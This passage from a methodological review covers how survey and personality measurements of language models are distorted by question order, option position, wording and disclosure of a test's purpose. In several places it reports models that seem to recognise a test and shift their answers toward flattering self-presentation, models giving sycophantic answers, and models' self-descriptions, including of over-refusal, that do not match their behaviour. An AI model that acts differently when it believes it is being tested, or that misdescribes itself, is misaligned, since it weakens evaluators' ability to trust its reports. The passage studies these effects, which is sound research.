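Here *h* is the original activation, *g* is a direction of length 1, and *m* is the average position along *g*. If the activation lies at 5 along *g* after a Yes and at 1 after a No, and *m* is 2, both end up at 2, so the position along *g* no longer carries information about which answer the model gave.

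Removing this direction across a band of layers left at most 15% of the coupling in any model. Armstrong's headline figure of 17% is the highest value for any model after sorting the pairs by how sure the model was of its second answer. Removing a random direction instead left between 75% and 106% of the coupling, so the reduction was probably not a general effect of disturbing the activations.

The direction probably does more than record an earlier answer. In two of the Qwen3 models, removing it also reversed 34% and 40% of the answers to questions asked alone, even when Armstrong left the first token untouched to limit the damage. These questions had no earlier answer to record, so the direction must also have encoded part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. In most of the other models, at least 90% of these answers stayed the same.

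The same direction can also have opposite effects on the next answer under different prompts. A later version of Qwen3-4B had positive couplings for 12% of pairs under the survey prompt, but 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. The parts of the model that carried the influence under the first prompt had the opposite effect under the second. Armstrong compared the two prompts inside six models and found this reversal in only one, so a change of role can reverse the influence, but there is no evidence here that it usually does.

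### Consistency and test awareness

The experiment is good evidence that an answer in the conversation can change the next one, even though the prompt contains no instruction to be consistent. It is less clear that the models are being consistent with *themselves*, because Armstrong inserted the first answers, and many of them must have contradicted what the model would have said. Answers that a model generates itself may have a different effect, and so may ratings on a five-point scale.

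The coupling also does not measure test awareness. Both versions of the conversation contain the same survey instruction and questions, so whatever the model recognises about the survey should be much the same in both, and the subtraction removes it. A model could have a large coupling without recognising a test, and one that recognises every test could have no coupling. The reversal in Qwen3-4B is not direct evidence of test awareness either, because the two prompts differ both in whether they mention a survey and in whether the model answers as a member of the public or as an assistant.

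Armstrong's results strengthen a rival explanation of the batch-size experiment, which is that GPT-4's scores shifted because its earlier ratings influenced its later ones. For this to make the profile more flattering, the earlier ratings would have to be flattering themselves and mostly lead to more flattering answers. Armstrong's mixture of positive and negative couplings neither confirms nor excludes this, because the questions were about chess and penguins. A researcher could test the explanation by inserting unflattering ratings for the first few items. If the later ratings were still as flattering as before, consistency with earlier answers could not be the reason.

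### Question order in simulated surveys

Kang tested the effect of question order using 18 pairs of yes/no questions, 10 of them from historical surveys. Like Armstrong, Kang wrote each possible first answer into the conversation, but then weighted it by how likely the model was to give it, to estimate how often each combination of answers would occur in each order.

The human benchmark is a regularity called the QQ equality. Order may change the share of people who say yes to each question, but the share who give *different* answers to the two questions stays about the same:

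q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) ≈ 0

In the Clinton–Gore poll, these shares were 22.1% and 22.5%, although each man's rating had moved by 7 or 8 points. The equality holds approximately across 72 sets of human data. For Kang's model, the two shares were within two percentage points of each other for 5 of the 18 pairs. They differed by more for the other 13, once by 98 points.

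Kang rightly warns against concluding that the model has order effects unlike those of humans. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model's answers were nearly deterministic, with a probability above 0.99 for one option in more than half of the measurements. A poll result of 57% reflects disagreement within a population, whereas a model that answers yes with probability 0.999 is more like a single respondent with a firm opinion, and changing the question order either leaves its answer alone or reverses it completely. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll helped little, since 7 of 8 pairs remained this extreme.

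The answers also depended on whether the letter A or B stood for a given option. For one pair, q was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other. Averaging the two gives 0.18, which makes the deviation from zero look small. For another pair, the total order effect (the sum of the changes in the two questions' yes rates) was 156 percentage points with one assignment and 5 with the other. An apparent effect of question order can therefore be largely due to the response format.

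Kang's results come from a single model, the same version of Qwen3-4B whose couplings reversed when the system prompt changed in Armstrong's study. Switching to the respondent prompt also changed some of Kang's results drastically, in one case moving q from −0.01 to −1.00. Other models may be steadier. Kang cites *CAPE*, which put personality items into a continuing conversation, as evidence that sensitivity to question order varies between models.

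Few studies compare models with people who answered the same questions. In the affordable-housing study, Cai and colleagues varied whether the nearby project or the distant one came first. The order changed the estimated difference between homeowners and renters by 0.10 to 0.37 points in four models. Among people, the difference changed by 0.04 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The difference between human owners and renters was only 0.285 points, so the larger model shifts could change the study's conclusion. But the human estimate was uncertain by about 0.2 points either way, and Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether any model was more sensitive to order than people were.

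*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares two orders of a 36-item questionnaire about media use, which a model completed in one go for each of 1,141 personas. One version kept the codebook's fixed order, and the other shuffled the items separately for each persona. The average gap between the simulated and real percentages was 16.8 points with the fixed order and 14.8 with the shuffled one. The direction of the errors did not change, and in both versions the personas reported too much use of generative AI and paid subscriptions and too little viewing of short-form video.

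Keeping the original order made the match slightly worse, though it should have improved the match if the model had reproduced human order effects. Part of the reason may be that the item on short-form video came directly after items on streaming services and YouTube. People who had just reported watching YouTube might leave YouTube clips out of their answer about short-form video, much as married people left marriage out of their answer about life. The model may have done this more than real respondents did, but the study did not test that explanation.

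Shuffling also changes each item's position in the questionnaire. In people, position can affect answers whatever the earlier questions were about. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) describes a rapport effect, where people become more open as an interview goes on, and a fatigue effect, where they become more careless. The evidence for both was slim and suggested they were small. A model does not get tired, but it may handle the fortieth item of a long prompt less well than the first, and the resulting change in its answers would look much like fatigue.

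None of these studies shows that models shift in the same direction as people. Kang had no human figures detailed enough for a direct comparison, and Armstrong's questions have no human data at all. Asking a model each question in a fresh context prevents earlier questions from affecting its answers, but it also removes an influence that was present when people answered. If the original survey asked about birth defects just before abortion, respondents' support for abortion may be 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been. A model given only the abortion question cannot reproduce that drop unless it has learned the published result.

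## Separating demand effects from sensitivity to wording

Putting "This is a personality test" in front of an item tells the model what the item is for, but it also makes the prompt longer and puts new words next to the item. Language models often change their answers when only such incidental features change, so a difference between two prompts is not enough to show a demand effect. The jump in conformity that Bose found between blind and named prompts is probably too large to come from incidental changes in wording, but a shift of a few tenths of a point on a rating scale could easily come from them. To interpret a shift that small, a researcher needs to know how far the answers move when the wording changes but the stated purpose stays the same.

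### Answers that followed the letter

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They read off the probability of each answer letter, then reordered the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. If a model responds only to content, A should be no more popular than any other letter once every option has had its turn there. For a question with *k* options, they defined

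A-bias = P(A, averaged over the orders) − 1/*k*

All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. One example in the paper is a question about whether a person has given birth in the past year. With "Yes" as A and "No" as B, the probabilities of A and B are 0.82 and 0.11. With the options swapped, they are 0.80 and 0.15. When each pair is rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of "Yes" is 88% in the first order and 16% in the second. The average is 52%, although most people answer no.

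After averaging over orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was nearer to uniform than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions. This suggests a simple explanation for some claims about whose opinions models share, because a model that answers almost at random will look most like whichever group of people is most evenly divided.

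### Typos as a control

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, used a control that is also useful for studying demand. They made 2,578 pairs of original and altered survey questions. Some alterations, such as a leading "Wouldn't you agree that...?" or a reversed list of options, are known to shift people's answers. Others, such as swapping two letters inside a word, should make no difference to people. If a typo shifts a model's answers as much as a leading question does, the leading question's effect is poor evidence that the model is responding to the slant.

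The nine models were all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. None matched the human pattern on all five biases, and all reacted significantly to some of the typos. Chat models trained on human feedback reacted less than their base versions to the changes that affect people, but usually more to the typos. The human pattern came from older studies and gave only the direction of each shift, so the comparison does not show whether the models shifted further than people would have.

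### The last option and the larger models

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine somewhat newer models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, in the original form and 11 altered forms, repeating each form 25 times, for 167,400 simulated interviews in total. Every model favoured the last option. When the researchers reversed the answer scale, Llama 3.1 8B chose one option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first.

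A preference for the last option can be compatible with a preference for A, because labels and positions can have separate effects. Dominguez-Olmedo et al. found that the A-bias persisted when they moved the letter A to other positions. The two studies also extracted answers differently, one from token probabilities and the other from generated text. *GYROval* (2026) concludes from a review of such studies that researchers still dispute the direction of the bias but not its size.

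The size of the position effect also varies with the material. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), position made a negligible difference across 17 models, with a slight preference for the first option. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), GPT models chose the second of two options 62% of the time in arms control scenarios and 50% of the time in another set of two-option questions.

A model's preference for answer options in a particular position does not bias the estimated demand effect if it is equally strong with and without the disclosure, because subtracting one average from the other removes it. But the disclosure might change the strength of the preference, so it is safer to randomise the order of the options in both conditions. *GYROval* reports that telling the model the order is random does not remove the preference.

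Rupprecht and colleagues also report that larger models were more robust, though even the largest reacted to paraphrases. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers to the altered question in more than half of cases, while Llama 3.2 1B did so in fewer than 5%. But a model also scores higher on this measure if its answers vary less from run to run. A model that chooses between two options with equal probability would produce identical counts in two runs of 25 only about 11% of the time, even if the question stayed the same. The smaller models did give more variable answers, and the study didn't run the original questions a second time, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

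One of the alterations was a demand cue that added the words "This is very important to my research! You better do not refuse the answer." This plea changed the answers less than reversing the scale did. In the larger models it had no effect on refusals or slightly reduced them, while in Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B it increased them. Rupprecht and colleagues did not test an unrelated sentence of the same length, so the models may have reacted to the plea's content or just to the extra text.

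### Paraphrases in more recent models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten questions about values. They used 30 system prompts that varied the tone and the description of the respondent, for instance "an average human being" or "a typical person". For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

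The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. Adding the two spreads is deliberately strict, and a combative tone changes more than the wording of a prompt. Even so, when asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer than it had to the first prompt under 25 of the 29 others. Larger models aren't always more stable, since GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o mini on two.

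Rewording can also change a study's conclusion. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a political questionnaire in Spanish and English. On the economic scale, one of five models showed a robust difference between the languages in the direction studied when the questionnaire used the official wording, compared with four when it was paraphrased.

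### Many answers from one wording

A researcher can easily ask a model the same question 1,000 times, but all 1,000 answers share one wording. If that wording raises the rating, repetition gives a more precise estimate of the raised rating without correcting it. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out, repeated answers from one model are not independent the way answers from different people are, and treating them as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow.

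Using many personas does not solve the problem. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) simulated shoppers who read a customer's message about a product and said whether they would be interested in buying it. An A/B test compares two such messages. To measure how often standard tests give false positives, Helm and Priebe had a language model write 50 paraphrases of "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", split them in half and compared the halves as if they were two different messages. A test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time.

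The sign test counts how many personas lean toward each message to check whether coin tosses could plausibly give such an uneven split. With 50 personas, it found a difference in 31% to 72% of samples, depending on the model and the number of paraphrases and repeats. These figures exclude one very small model that always said yes.

The test fails because a paraphrase tends to push many personas in the same direction. Helm and Priebe express the log-odds that persona *i* says yes to paraphrase *j* as

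log-odds = persona's usual level + *u*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here *u*ⱼ is the paraphrase's effect on everybody and εᵢⱼ is its additional effect on one persona. The share of the wording variance that comes from *u*ⱼ is called ρ, and they estimated it at between 0.09 and 0.48 in the nine usable models. It follows from this model that *N* personas who read the same paraphrase tell a researcher as much about the average effect of rewording as

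*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent personas would. With 100 personas and a ρ of 0.45, that is 2.2. Adding more personas barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 2.2.

Their remedy is a permutation test that treats each paraphrase, instead of each persona, as one observation:

1. Pair each paraphrase of message A with one of message B, and average the difference in answers over all personas and repeats.
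2. Average these differences to get the overall effect.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random, as if the labels A and B had been swapped, and average again. Do this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the two messages are equivalent, the labels are arbitrary, so the real average should be similar to the averages computed with flipped labels. On the divided sneaker paraphrases, this test gave false positives in 2% to 8% of samples with 50 personas.

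The published equations give both messages the same *u*ⱼ, which would cancel when one message is subtracted from the other. In the experiment, the two halves contained different paraphrases, so the effects didn't cancel. Helm and Priebe also claim that with enough personas the test will detect any real effect, whatever the number of paraphrases. That cannot be right for a single pair, because flipping the sign of one difference leaves its size unchanged and the p-value is always 1. With five pairs there are 32 combinations of signs, so an exact version of the test cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, and needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level.

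With a fixed number of queries, it is usually better to add paraphrases than repeats. In comparisons of sneakers and boots with 50 personas and Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, the test detected a difference in 49% of samples with 5 paraphrases and 20 repeats, and in 100% with 20 paraphrases and 5 repeats. However, adding paraphrases does not make a result hold for other models. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model preferred sneakers, while Qwen's model of the same size preferred boots.

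### Ten wordings with and without the purpose

The same approach works for purpose disclosure. Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of a prompt containing the item "I get stressed out easily", rated from 1 to 5. She gives each version to a model in three forms: with no added sentence, with a neutral sentence and with a sentence disclosing the purpose. In one version, the neutral sentence is "This is an English sentence" and the disclosure is "This is a personality test", both five words long. The other versions use different pairs, also matched in length. The numbers below are invented, and each is the average of 200 answers.

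| Version | No added sentence | Neutral sentence | Purpose disclosed | Disclosed minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | +0.2 |
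| Average | 2.50 | 2.30 | 2.10 | −0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

A researcher who used only one wording per condition could have found that the disclosure raised the rating or lowered it, depending on the wordings she chose. The rating would have risen by 0.3 if she had compared version 2 without an added sentence to version 10 with the disclosure, and fallen by 1.1 if she had used versions 5 and 6 instead.

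Across all ten versions, disclosure lowers the average by 0.40 compared with no added sentence. The neutral sentence lowers it by 0.20, so half of the apparent demand effect comes from adding any sentence. The remaining 0.20 is about as large as the standard deviation within each set, but that standard deviation describes the spread of individual wordings, and an average over ten of them is more stable.

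The sign-flip test uses the last column. Ten differences have 1,024 combinations of signs, and 36 of these give an average at least 0.20 away from zero. The p-value is therefore 36/1,024, or about 0.035, which is moderate evidence that the disclosure itself lowers the rating. If she had treated the 2,000 answers in each set as independent, the evidence would have looked overwhelming. Assuming single answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.03, instead of the 0.07 calculated from the ten differences.

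She also has to keep the signs when she averages the differences. The average *absolute* difference in the last column is 0.26, and it would be above zero even if disclosure raised the rating as often as it lowered it. For this reason, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* uses absolute differences to measure how sensitive a model is to the prompt and signed differences to test for a consistent direction.

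*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) makes a similar comparison with real data. It scored simulated participants under three wordings of one prompt and under four prompt designs. In all four combinations of model and study, the scores varied less between wordings than between designs. The comparison is slightly biased toward this result because there were more designs than wordings, and the gap between the highest and lowest of four random numbers tends to be about a fifth larger than for three.

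### Choosing the neutral sentence

The neutral sentence can itself have an effect, as in the invented example. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers and asked language models which was better. The labels changed many of the verdicts, even though the same model had written both answers. It is therefore sensible to use several neutral sentences, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one.

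A control sentence should not give the model a new instruction. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder about a reasoning error with a control of similar length, a reminder to give a clear, properly formatted answer. That control suits a reasoning task, but in a personality questionnaire, asking the model to answer carefully might change its conscientiousness score.

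Even when the two sentences match in length, only the disclosure contains the words "personality" and "test". *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) deals with a similar problem in safety tests. Each prompt begins with the same sentence about being a helpful assistant. One version adds that the conversation is a formal safety evaluation, and another adds that the company logs responses to improve its service, without using "test", "evaluation" or "benchmark". The second version controls for the mention of being watched. For a questionnaire, a researcher could also disclose the purpose in other words, such as "Your answers will show what you are like". If the rating falls by the same amount, the word "test" did not cause the drop.

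The paraphrases need checking too, because a change of meaning can look like sensitivity to wording. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because one model refused the survey's original question, "How important is God". The reworded question had the worst noise-to-signal ratio of the ten, with a median of 1.45, which fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording. Devbunova used a model to rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions and found that some rewrites included answers the model had filled in. After she removed them, the share of rewrites that her usual probe classified as tests rose from 55–70% to 94–95%. Without that check, she would have substantially underestimated the effect of the format.

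## Questionnaire designs that measure and reduce the distortion

Neutral sentences and paraphrases can show that a disclosure changed a model's answers, but they don't make the questionnaire harder to answer flatteringly. Psychologists who test job applicants face a similar problem, because applicants have a reason to describe themselves as diligent and calm. Since the 1940s, some have used forced choice, in which the respondent compares statements instead of rating each one alone. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a forced-choice test for language models and measured how well it resists deliberate self-flattery.

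### Pairs of equally flattering statements

A respondent who wants to look good can rate "Get stressed out easily" as very inaccurate. The paired test puts that statement beside "Find it difficult to get down to work" and asks which is more accurate, on a scale from 1 (the left one, by far) to 7 (the right one, by far). On a nine-point scale of social desirability, the first statement scores 1.93 and the second 1.95. Admitting to stress looks about as bad as admitting to procrastination, so the wish to look good no longer favours either answer. Desirable statements are matched in the same way, so "Respect others" appears with "Remain calm under pressure", which also scores 9.

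GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the desirability scores. As a check, Okada and colleagues had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ones. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs from 98 statements in a public Big Five inventory. It first minimised the largest desirability gap within any pair, then reduced the total mismatch. The two statements in each pair concern different traits, and each trait appears 12 times. The largest gap in the finished test is 0.18 points and the average is 0.03.

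This matching uses general desirability, which may differ from what a particular researcher wants. "Do things according to a plan" and "Have a vivid imagination" both score 7.93, but a respondent who thinks the test is for an accounting job has a clear reason to choose the first. If the prompt predicts that models will report getting stressed easily, a respondent trying to confirm the prediction can choose the statement about stress, whatever it is paired with. Matched pairs therefore protect against socially desirable responding much better than against answers shaped by a disclosed hypothesis.

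### Why the pairs need their own scoring model

A simple scoring method would give a point to the trait whose statement the respondent prefers. Every respondent would then get 30 points from 30 pairs, so a higher score on one trait would mean a lower score on another. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which traits are stronger within one respondent, but not whether one respondent is more conscientious than another.

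Okada and colleagues instead estimated all five trait levels together with a model from item response theory, the branch of statistics that infers a trait from the pattern of answers. For each pair, the model assumes that

preference for the right statement = (*a*ᵣθᵣ − *a*ₗθₗ) / √2

Here θ is the respondent's level on the trait a statement measures, *a* is how strongly the statement reflects that trait (negative if the statement is reverse-coded), and the subscripts stand for right and left. A set of thresholds then converts the preference into probabilities for the seven answers.

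Suppose a respondent has an agreeableness of 1.0 and a conscientiousness of 0.4, and compares "Treat all people equally" on the left with "Complete tasks successfully" on the right. If *a* is 1 for both, the preference is (0.4 − 1.0)/√2 = −0.42, which favors the left statement. If the respondent exaggerates both traits by one point, to 2.0 and 1.4, the difference is still 0.6, so the answer stays the same.

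The same arithmetic limits what the test can detect, because in all 30 published pairs, both statements describe the admired end of their traits or both describe the opposite end. If every statement reflected its trait equally strongly, a respondent with five admirable traits and one with five equally bad traits would give identical answers. Differences in *a* preserve some information about the overall level, but the test is least sensitive to differences in that level, which are what a model fakes when it tries to look good. A small shift in the paired scores therefore shows that the attempt had little effect on them, not that the model has stopped trying.

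### Honest and flattering answers from 50 personas

Okada and colleagues created 50 personas, each with five randomly drawn target trait scores that were correlated as they are in people. They turned the scores into descriptions made of adjectives and qualifiers such as "extremely" and "a bit". Nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as each persona, completing 1,800 questionnaires in total. Each model completed four questionnaires per persona, one for each combination of format and instruction. The models either rated the 60 statements from 1 to 7 or compared them in pairs, and were told either to answer honestly or to give a really good impression.

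For each trait, the shift is a persona's score under the second instruction minus its score under the first, with the sign reversed for neuroticism. The effect size is

*d*_z = mean shift / standard deviation of the shifts

Salecha and colleagues reported GPT-4's shift of 1.20 in a different unit, human standard deviations. They divided the shift by the standard deviation of people's scores, whereas the effect size *d*_z divides it by the standard deviation of the shift across personas. In the invented example below, four personas answer on a five-point scale, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7.

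| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts of the four personas | 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.0, 0.6, 1.0, 1.6 |
| Mean shift | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of the shifts | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| *d*_z | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Shift in human standard deviations | 0.29 | 1.14 |

Model B's average exaggeration is four times as large as Model A's, but Model A's *d*_z is about four times as large as Model B's because its exaggeration is more consistent. A *d*_z of 1.2 is therefore different from a shift of 1.2 human standard deviations, and converting between them requires both the standard deviation of the model's shifts and the human standard deviation.

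When the nine models answered with ratings, telling them to make a good impression moved all five traits in the admired direction in every model, and all 45 tests were significant at the 1% level. With matched pairs, 4of the 45 tests were significant. The effect size was smaller for every model, although some still shifted noticeably.

The contrast between 45 and 4 makes the paired test look slightly better than it is. Thirty comparisons give less information than 60 ratings, so the scores are noisier. This makes the shifts more variable, which lowers *d*_z even if the average shift stays the same. A nonsignificant result with 50 personas also doesn't mean that the shift is zero.

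The paired test was worse at recovering the personas' target traits. Under honest instructions, its estimated scores often correlated less strongly with the target scores than those from ratings, though the correlation was still 0.50 or above for most models. At 0.50, the targets account for a quarter of the variation in the estimated scores. The paired test may do worse partly because it collects half as many answers and partly because pairs are weak at measuring a persona's overall level. Okada and colleagues recommend ratings for recovering a persona under honest conditions, and matched pairs when the situation encourages self-presentation.

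### Faking on request

The instruction to make a good impression shows how far a model can distort a profile when asked to, but not whether it does so when it merely recognises a personality test. The honest condition isn't a neutral baseline, since a model that flatters its persona equally under both instructions would have a *d*_z of zero.

Research on people gives some reason to expect smaller distortions when respondents aren't told to fake. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, found that people fake more on forced-choice tests when an experimenter tells them to than when they are applying for a job. For ordinary rating scales, they cite an earlier meta-analysis in which instructed faking raised scores by 0.50 standard deviations when different people were told to fake and to answer honestly, and by 0.70 when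 the same people received both instructions. Three other meta-analyses compared real applicants with non-applicants and reported average differences of 0.30, 0.53 and 0.70. The 0.30 is much lower than the instructed figures, but the 0.70 is not, so experiments on instructed faking don't reliably overstate how much applicants fake.

Forced-choice tests also vary in how well they resist faking. In the same meta-analysis, faking raised conscientiousness scores by 1.27 standard deviations on fully ipsative tests, but by 0.49 on quasi-ipsative ones, where a higher score on one trait need not lower the others. Results also differ between individual studies. In one, the shift was 0.26 with forced choice and 0.96 with single statements, while in another, faking affected both formats about equally.

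Okada and colleagues note that researchers could use the same effect size without asking for a good impression. A direct test of spontaneous distortion would replace one of the two instructions with a neutral sentence and the other with "This is a personality test", then compare ratings with matched pairs again. They did not run this comparison, so the evidence that matched pairs reduce spontaneous distortion in models is still indirect.

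### Cheaper changes to the prompt

Asking each item in a fresh context is the simplest precaution, but the model can still tell what the item is about. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, started a new session for every answer and found that the models still leaned toward socially desirable answers. They simulated 5,441 Americans with three models and asked them ten questions from a 2020 election survey, on subjects such as refugees, gun regulation and health insurance. Nine of the questions had an answer recognisable as socially desirable.

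The desirability gap measures how much further the simulated answers lean toward the admired option than the real respondents' answers did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average gap was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. On all nine questions, the admired answer was also the more left-wing one, so part of the gap may be political.

The study then tried four changes to the prompt. This table shows the effect of each one on the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks effects whose 95% interval across questions excludes zero.

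| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, third-person wording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reverse-coded questions | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to value logic and evidence | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Request for sincere answers | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

The request for sincerity said that there were no correct or desirable answers and that nobody would judge the responses. Such assurances are standard in surveys on sensitive subjects, yet this one made GPT-4.1-mini's answers less like people's. The text about judgement and authenticity may have signalled that the questions were part of a study. The extra length could also be responsible, because the experiment did not test neutral text of the same length.

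Reverse coding had inconsistent effects, partly because questions are hard to reverse. The original survey asked whether it is better or worse for a man to work while a woman looks after the home. The reversed version asked about a couple who share both tasks, which is arguably a different subject, and all three models did much worse on it. In the personality experiment by Salecha and colleagues, reversing every item roughly halved GPT-4's shift, but possibly by making the test less sensitive. Reverse-coded items are more useful when mixed with ordinary ones, because researchers can then estimate a model's general tendency to agree.

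The third-person wording asked what "this respondent" would think instead of asking the model directly, and also replaced some loaded words. When Chapala and colleagues changed only the grammatical person, the gap shrank reliably for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Third-person wording resembles the predictor role that Gui and Toubia gave their models, and it suits simulations of people for the same reason. It's much less suitable for measuring a model's own answers, because it asks about somebody else.

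### Disguised and indirect tests

Another approach is to hide what the test measures. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) turns scale items into sentences with a blank for the degree. A model might complete "I ___ get stressed out easily" with "rarely" or "often". This does little to hide the test's purpose, because the sentence still describes the same behaviour and "rarely" is clearly the more flattering word.

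In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) used a better-disguised test from the 1930s, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures. In theory, the stories reveal feelings and conflicts that the storyteller would not report. Fifteen models that can interpret images each wrote 63 stories, three for each combination of seven pictures and three wordings of the instructions. Other models then scored the stories on eight dimensions, after their scoring was checked against expert ratings of 90 existing stories.

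The models scored well on understanding relationships and poorly on handling aggression. The low scores may reflect a real limitation, but Dzega and colleagues point out that a model may instead infer from the prompt that it is taking a psychological test and avoid aggressive content. Even this instrument may therefore not prevent models from recognizing that they are being tested. Larger and newer models generally scored higher, which suggests that the scores partly measure skill at writing stories.

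Changing the format can also change what a test measures. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used both direct statements and short scenarios with four possible responses to ask about the same 12 tendencies, such as refusing too readily. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. If a disguised test gives a less flattering profile than a direct one, the disguise may have removed a distortion, or the two tests may measure different things. Deciding which is true requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

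### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Researchers can check a persona's answers against its target traits and a simulated population's answers against those of real people. A model answering as itself has neither benchmark, so several researchers have compared its answers with its behavior.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five test and a questionnaire about self-control. In separate conversations, the models also did tasks that psychologists use to measure risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about one's own confidence, and sycophancy. Each model did every task 27 times, under different prompts, temperatures and random seeds. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting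 the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but was only weakly and inconsistently related to sycophancy.

That is a demanding test, because broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Much of the same team therefore tried more specific questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their intentions in the task that followed, with statements such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at 0.07 at most.

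Moving the task to a new conversation reduced the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02), so the questionnaire had evidently changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A researcher who ran both in one conversation might have mistaken the agreement between answers and behaviour for a stable disposition.

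Models also varied widely around these averages. Across all four tasks, including a test of implicit bias on which the researchers expected a negative correlation, the correlation within the same conversation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

Contreras tested whether the problem is that the questions were designed for people. He wrote 300 new items about language models' own behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The answers formed five very consistent scales. He then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five qualities. The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their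 behaviour was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. The correlation for caution, the quality that people rated most reliably, was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

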